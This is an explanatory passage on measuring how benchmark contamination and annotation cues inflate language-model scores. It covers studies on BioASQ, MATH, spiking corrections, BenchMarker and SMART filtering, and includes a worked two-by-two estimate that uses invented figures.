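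Without nouns, Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. With 400 items per task, this 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true gap could be as large as Mistral Large 3's 13 points. If Grok really is different, reasoning may help it reconstruct the missing words on ANLI, but one model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning models generally behave this way.

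### Background knowledge in BioASQ

A model can also answer correctly from a damaged input because it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, which come with passages of biomedical evidence. They damaged the passages but not the questions. A classifier that saw only the questions got 64.5% right on recent test sets, slightly less than the 64.9% it would have got by always giving the most common answer, so the questions had no obvious cues.

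Without any evidence, five models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance on BioASQ. Without the premise, the same models kept 26 to 51% on MNLI. These figures use AUC because the models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was damaged. With only the nouns and verbs of the passages, the models kept 83 to 96% on BioASQ. The corresponding range on MNLI was 38 to 47%, but the MNLI hypotheses had also lost words, which may have lowered the scores.

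Memory of BioASQ's questions could produce the same result, so the researchers looked at questions written after some of the models' training cutoffs. Too few of these were yes-or-no questions, so they used questions that ask for a short fact. Without evidence, models did about as well on the newer short-fact questions as on the older ones. Biomedical knowledge is therefore the most likely explanation. An evaluator who had looked only at accuracy after damage might have blamed cues or contamination.

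### Whether MNLI's scores are inflated

The study at least partly explains why accuracy survives damage to the input. It doesn't establish that MNLI is uncontaminated or that memorization has no effect on published MNLI scores. Memorization can even lower retention while raising a score, which makes a contaminated model look less robust. Suppose a model would score 80% on intact items without memorization and 70% when the nouns are removed, so that R is 79%. If the model has memorized some items but can't recognize them without their nouns, it might score 90% on the intact items and still 70% on the damaged ones, which lowers R to 65%.

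Comparing accuracy on intact items doesn't settle the question either. The models scored 98 to 100% on the new MNLI-style items and 67 to 89% on MNLI. They did better on the new items partly because the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label. That difference in difficulty could easily hide a few points of inflation on MNLI. To measure it, an evaluator would need new MNLI-style items as close to the originals in difficulty as GSM1k is to GSM8K.

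## Estimating how many points each source adds

An evaluator who finds that a model has memorized test items still doesn't know how many points to take off its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models (models without instruction tuning) on 20 benchmarks. Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test items word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test items and 96.3% of HumanEval's.

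To adjust for this, the paper calculates an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2 to 17.2. Its average over all the benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last of the four models. The correction is right only if ERNIE would have failed every reproduced item without having seen it.

The same figures imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the GSM8K problems it didn't reproduce and 92% of those it did. If the two groups are equally hard, memorization added about 5 points to the GSM8K score, rather than 74. That estimate could be too low, because ERNIE may have memorized problems that it didn't write out. The comparison is useless on HumanEval, because ERNIE reproduced all but 6 of the 164 problems.

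### Memorization and exploitation measured separately

Researchers can measure the effect directly if they control what a model trains on. The distinction between memorization and exploitation comes from an experiment of this kind by Magar and Schwartz. They divided a benchmark's test items at random into two groups and mixed one group, with its labels, into the Wikipedia text they used to pretrain BERT. They also mixed in the benchmark's training split. They then took two measurements:

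- *Memorization*: after pretraining, the model fills in the missing label of each test item. The measure is its accuracy on the seen items minus its accuracy on the unseen ones.
- *Exploitation*: after the usual fine-tuning on the training split, the model does the task itself. The measure is again the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen items.

Because chance decided which items the model saw, neither measure depends on the seen items being easier.

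One of the benchmarks was SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled with five levels of sentiment. With 200 copies of the contaminated data in the pretraining text, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was still 15 points, but exploitation was below 1. Each group had only 1,000 items, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of a few points. Even so, the model had clearly memorized many labels that did little to raise its score.

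When the contaminated data came in the first third of pretraining, exploitation rose as high as 17 points and exceeded measured memorization. The model benefited from labels it couldn't fully reproduce when asked. When the data came in the last third, exploitation disappeared, although memorization stayed fairly high. A recall probe can therefore overstate or understate the effect on the score.

### Copies, model size and sampling temperature

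BERT only had to choose a label, but many current benchmarks require a model to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how contamination affects these benchmarks. They pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set.

The scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models up to about 10 copies, then rose sharply at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though those copies made up a smaller share of their training data. The researchers trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies were about 20% of the smallest model's data and 2% of the largest's.

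Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the uncontaminated models' loss on the reference solutions (a measure of how improbable the solutions are under a model) and estimated the lowest loss such models could reach with unlimited computing power. Almost all the models trained with one copy of the test set in their data had a loss below that estimate. A method based on probabilities could therefore find strong evidence of exposure in a model whose score has barely changed.

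A model benefits from a memorized solution only if it reproduces it token after token. If it has a 99% chance of choosing each next token correctly, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. The sampling temperature affects that chance because it controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable one. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and by nearly 100% on 400-token solutions. With 1,000 copies, the same change reduced overall scores by a factor of up to 40.

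Contamination can therefore raise the same model's score by a lot or hardly at all, depending on the sampling temperature, which evaluators don't always report. Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum", but this may not carry over to capable models. Their models could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination, so they had little chance of reaching the right answer once they strayed from the memorized text. A strong model might stray from it and still solve the problem.

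Rewording the problems or changing their numbers also brought scores back to almost zero, with up to 316 copies. Singh found a much smaller loss in LeakScale, where the gain from randomly assigned exposure survived paraphrasing. LeakScale used far larger models and only asked them to choose among four values, so both results may be right for their own settings.

Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect, and fine-tuning on MATH's training split raised the loss of models that had seen more than about 10 copies of the test set. These models were learning to solve such problems but also forgetting the memorized solutions. The scoring software affected results too. A widely used program accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions before the researchers helped correct it, so a model that reproduced every solution perfectly would have scored about 70%.

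### Spiking the training data to correct a score

Developers can't train a second copy of every large model without the test items. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a smaller experiment, in which a developer deliberately inserts some test items into the training data at known rates and holds others out. Comparing the two sets shows how the model behaves on items it has certainly seen, which helps estimate what it would have scored without the accidental contamination.

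The method uses two predictions for each item. The first, m, is the probability that the item was in the training data. It comes from a likelihood score such as Min-K%++, converted to a probability using the spiked items. The second, c, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. It comes from another language model's confidence in the correct answer, adjusted on items known to be clean. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average over all items of

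m × c + (1 − m) × y

Suppose a model gets an item right, m is 0.9, and c is 0.4. The item then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer. If m were 0, it would count as a full correct answer.

Wei and colleagues tested this on the Hubble models, which come in pairs. Both models in a pair had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same 500 billion tokens of text, except that one model's text also included test items from five benchmarks, each inserted between 0 and 256 times at random. The correction should recover the clean model's score. They drew sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the root-mean-square error on MMLU in percentage points. In the last two columns, the contaminated items had 64 or 256 copies and came only from the easiest or the hardest items.

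| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items contaminated | Hard items contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Give less weight to items that are probably contaminated | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Replace every answer with its prediction c | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combine both predictions | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |
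| Drop items above a threshold chosen as in ConTAM | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 15.3 |

When randomly chosen items are heavily contaminated, the combined method cuts the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. Since 30% of the items were contaminated, the uncorrected error of 13.1 points means exposure raised accuracy on those items by roughly 44 points. With one copy of each contaminated item, no method does much better than leaving the score uncorrected. Such items are very hard to detect from the likelihood score, but they also inflate the benchmark score very little.

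The last two columns matter more in practice, because items rarely leak at random. If only easy items leaked, the model would have got nearly all of them right anyway, and correcting the score makes it less accurate. If only hard items leaked, the clean items are too easy to represent the benchmark, and even the best method is off by 10.5 points. A developer usually doesn't know which case applies.

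Spiking with ten items was enough to calibrate the likelihood score, and Wikipedia passages often worked about as well as items from the benchmark. But the prediction c requires several hundred clean items. The Hubble experiments also covered only exact copies, and nobody outside the company can spike a model that already exists.

The correction also does not remove any points that annotation artifacts add to the score, because the clean model and the model that supplies c can use the same cues.

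### Flagging the same items for both problems

Balepur and colleagues designed BenchMarker to check each multiple-choice item for contamination, annotation artifacts, and writing errors. They applied it to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks.

To detect contamination, the tool searches Google for the question and its correct answer, and GPT-5 checks whether any page contains the item in nearly the same form. To detect shortcuts, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each try to answer from the choices alone and then guess the missing question. The tool flags the item if most of the models choose correctly but guess a different question from the real one.

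The researchers compared these flags with human judgments using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.44 for contamination and 0.61 for shortcuts. When the contamination flag appeared, it was right 86% of the time. But the published figures imply that it caught only about 56% of the items that people had found online, so many items in the "clean" group were also on the web.

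The tool found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The benchmark's shortcut rate depends heavily on how a shortcut is defined. Models answered 83% of the items correctly from the choices alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts once the tool excluded cases where the models had inferred the right question. The dispute over choices-only prompts includes whether the other correct answers are harmless, and some of them may come from recall of the item.

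Ten models averaged 0.81 on items found online and 0.76 on the rest. Contamination does not explain all of this 5-point gap, because the averages pool different benchmarks. Most of the items found online come from MMLU and ARC, which are easier than some of the others. If these items had been exactly as easy as the other items in their own benchmark, the pooled averages would still have differed by about 2 points (0.78 and 0.76).

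The remaining difference comes mostly from MMLU, where the models scored 0.85 on items found online and 0.75 on the others. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, they did slightly worse on the items found online. MMLU questions that circulate widely may also cover better-known facts and so be easier. Balepur and colleagues repeated the analysis with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each item's difficulty while allowing for the ability of whoever answers it. Contaminated items were again rated easier, but they could be easier questions or memorized ones, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers and memorization also makes an item look easy.

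With all benchmarks pooled, models averaged 0.77 both on items with a shortcut and on items without one. When each benchmark counted equally, they scored 0.73 on items with a shortcut and 0.77 on the rest. Shortcuts are unlikely to have made models worse. The lower score probably comes from the definition of a shortcut, which excludes items whose questions are easy to guess, and those items may be easy in general.

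Removing the items flagged for contamination did not change the ranking of the ten models, nor did removing those flagged for shortcuts. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places. The scores could still be inflated, because inflation that affects all ten models equally would not change the ranking.

### A two-by-two estimate

BenchMarker's comparisons use one flag at a time. An evaluator who has both flags for every item can use them to sort the items into four groups, and can add a reference model to account for differences in difficulty between seen and unseen items. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a search of the suspect model's training data identifies the "seen" items, and a partial-input classifier identifies the "cue-solvable" ones.

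| Group | Share of items (%) | Suspect model (%) | Reference model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen and cue-solvable | 20 | 95 | 88 |
| Seen only | 30 | 85 | 72 |
| Cue-solvable only | 20 | 88 | 86 |
| Neither | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| All items | 100 | 83.1 | 77.4 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Among cue-solvable items, the suspect model does 7 points better on seen items than on unseen ones (95 − 88). The reference model does 2 points better (88 − 86) without having seen either group, so 2 points reflect easier items. Exposure added the other 5.
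2. Among the remaining items, the suspect's advantage is 15 points (85 − 70) and the reference model's is 2 (72 − 70), so exposure added 13.
3. Weighted by the size of each group, exposure added 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 13, or 4.9 points, to the overall score.
4. Without exposure, the suspect would have scored 90 on the first group and 72 on the second. Cue-solvable items then have an 18-point advantage among both seen items (90 − 72) and unseen ones (88 − 70). They make up 40% of the benchmark, so cues added at most 0.4 × 18, or 7.2 points.

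That leaves 83.1 − 4.9 − 7.2, or 71.0 points, for competence, background knowledge and lucky guesses.

The 7.2 points are a maximum because cue-solvable items may also be easier for legitimate reasons. The reference model can't correct for this, because its 16-point advantage on the same items could mean either that they are easier or that it uses the cues too. If it used no cues, and the items were equally easy for both models, cues would have added 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points, to the suspect's score. Newly written items with and without the cues, matched for difficulty, would narrow the range between 0.8 and 7.2.

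Even the maximum holds only if cue-solvable items are no harder than the others apart from their cues. It also doesn't account for accuracy lost to misleading cues. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with InferSent, cues lowered accuracy on items where they pointed to the wrong label. Such items belong to the groups that aren't cue-solvable, so 71.0 is too low if the suspect model would do better on them without relying on cues.

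### Points that either source would supply

Exposure adds 13 points where there is no cue but only 5 where there is one. A model that already gets an item right from a cue gains nothing by remembering the answer. The number of points credited to each source therefore depends on which source the evaluator removes first.

| Removed first | Exposure (points) | Cues, at most (points) | Remaining score |
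|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 4.9 | 7.2 | 71.0 |
| Cues | 6.5 | 5.6 | 71.0 |

The two orders differ by 1.6 points, which is the 8-point difference in the effect of exposure multiplied by the 20% of items that are both seen and cue-solvable. Either source alone would supply those points. Filtering the test items out of the training data would lower the score by 4.9 points, and removing the cues without changing the model would lower it by up to 5.6. Doing both would lower it by up to 12.1, more than the sum of the separate effects. An evaluator should either state the order or report the 1.6 points as shared.

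Cues left fewer errors for exposure to correct, which is enough to explain the smaller effect on cue-solvable items without any special interaction between memory and cues. Without exposure, the suspect model would have missed 10% of the seen cue-solvable items and 28% of the other seen items. Exposure corrected about half of the errors in each group (5 of 10 percentage points and 13 of 28).

### Where the estimate can go wrong

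The method assumes that, without exposure, the suspect model would have scored higher on seen items than on unseen ones by the same number of points as the reference model did. As with reworded items, the reference model should be uncontaminated and about as accurate as the suspect model, and using several reference models is safer than using one.

The two-by-two table also assumes that exposure helps only on the items the model saw. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, the unseen half of the items gained as much as the seen half, so the table would have put the effect of exposure near zero. Wei and colleagues leave such gains uncorrected because they regard them as part of generalization. That is reasonable if the gain carries over to the ability the benchmark should measure, but not if it is confined to the benchmark's style.

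Wrong labels can distort the estimate more than either assumption. Suppose the search finds only 56% of the seen items, as BenchMarker did with items online, and never flags an unseen one. The "unseen" groups then contain many memorized items, which raises their accuracy and shrinks the apparent effects from 13 points to 9.0 and from 5 points to 3.5. The evaluator also applies these smaller effects to fewer items, so the estimate for exposure falls from 4.9 points to 1.9. Checking a sample of items by hand would show how many the search misses.

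The cue labels also contain errors. The classifier gets some items without a cue right by luck, and these are then labeled cue-solvable, which usually makes the cue effect look smaller. The evaluator shouldn't label items by whether the suspect model itself can answer them from the choices alone, because memorized items could then be labeled cue-solvable.

Finally, the estimates need intervals. With 1,000 items and the two models' answers treated as independent, the approximate 95% margins are:

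- exposure on cue-solvable items: 5 ± 9 points
- exposure on the other items: 13 ± 10 points
- exposure overall: 4.9 ± 3.4 points
- cues overall: 7.2 ± 3.4 points

The overall effect of exposure is probably real, but its effect on cue-solvable items could be zero. The 8-point difference between the first two effects has a margin of error of about 13 points, so 1,000 items are too few to show that memory helped less where there was a cue. With 10,000 items, the margin of error on the overall effect would be about 1.1 points.

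A bootstrap gives better intervals, because both models answer the same items and tend to miss the same ones. The evaluator draws items at random with replacement, keeps both models' answers to each item together, and repeats the whole calculation a few thousand times. The resulting interval accounts only for the chance selection of items, not for errors in the labels or a poor choice of reference model.

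### Filtering out both problems at once

Some researchers would rather delete doubtful items than estimate their effect. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, do this with seven open-weight models. Their method, SMART, removes three kinds of item:

- *easy* items, which all seven models answer correctly with a confidence above 0.8 (it keeps a random tenth of these)
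- *contaminated* items, which all seven answer correctly from the choices alone, again with a confidence above 0.8
- *similar* items, for which it finds clusters of near-duplicates and removes half of each cluster

SMART's "contaminated" label is misleading because models can also answer correctly without seeing the question by using a cue or inferring the question. SMART labels 4.4% of MMLU and 3.5% of ARC as contaminated, while BenchMarker found online 45% of the items it sampled from MMLU and 39% of those it sampled from ARC. The two tools measure different things, and SMART's label doesn't reliably show whether items leaked.

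Filtering removed 68.9% of ARC, 43.0% of MMLU and 34.3% of CommonsenseQA (CSQA). Qwen2-72B's score fell from 93.9 to 83.0 on ARC and from 84.1 to 74.3 on MMLU. As with Cao and colleagues' filtering of HellaSwag, these drops can't be used to estimate inflation. The ranking of 29 models hardly changed, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.95 on each benchmark.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. On ARC, the correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845 after filtering, while a random subset of the same size gave 0.774. The correlation barely changed on MMLU and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA. SMART may therefore shorten ARC and make it more informative, but these results don't show that it removed contamination or cues. SMART also changes what a benchmark covers, since it deleted 73% of MMLU's questions on high-school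 government and politics but only 4% of those on abstract algebra.

In the invented example, removing every seen or cue-solvable item would leave only the last group, where both models score 70, so the suspect model's 5.7-point lead would disappear. A reader could correctly infer from the filtered scores that the lead didn't come from greater ability on the remaining items, but couldn't tell where it did come from. With the two-by-two table, the reader can attribute 4.9 points of the lead to exposure and the other 0.8 to the suspect model's slightly better results on cue-solvable items.
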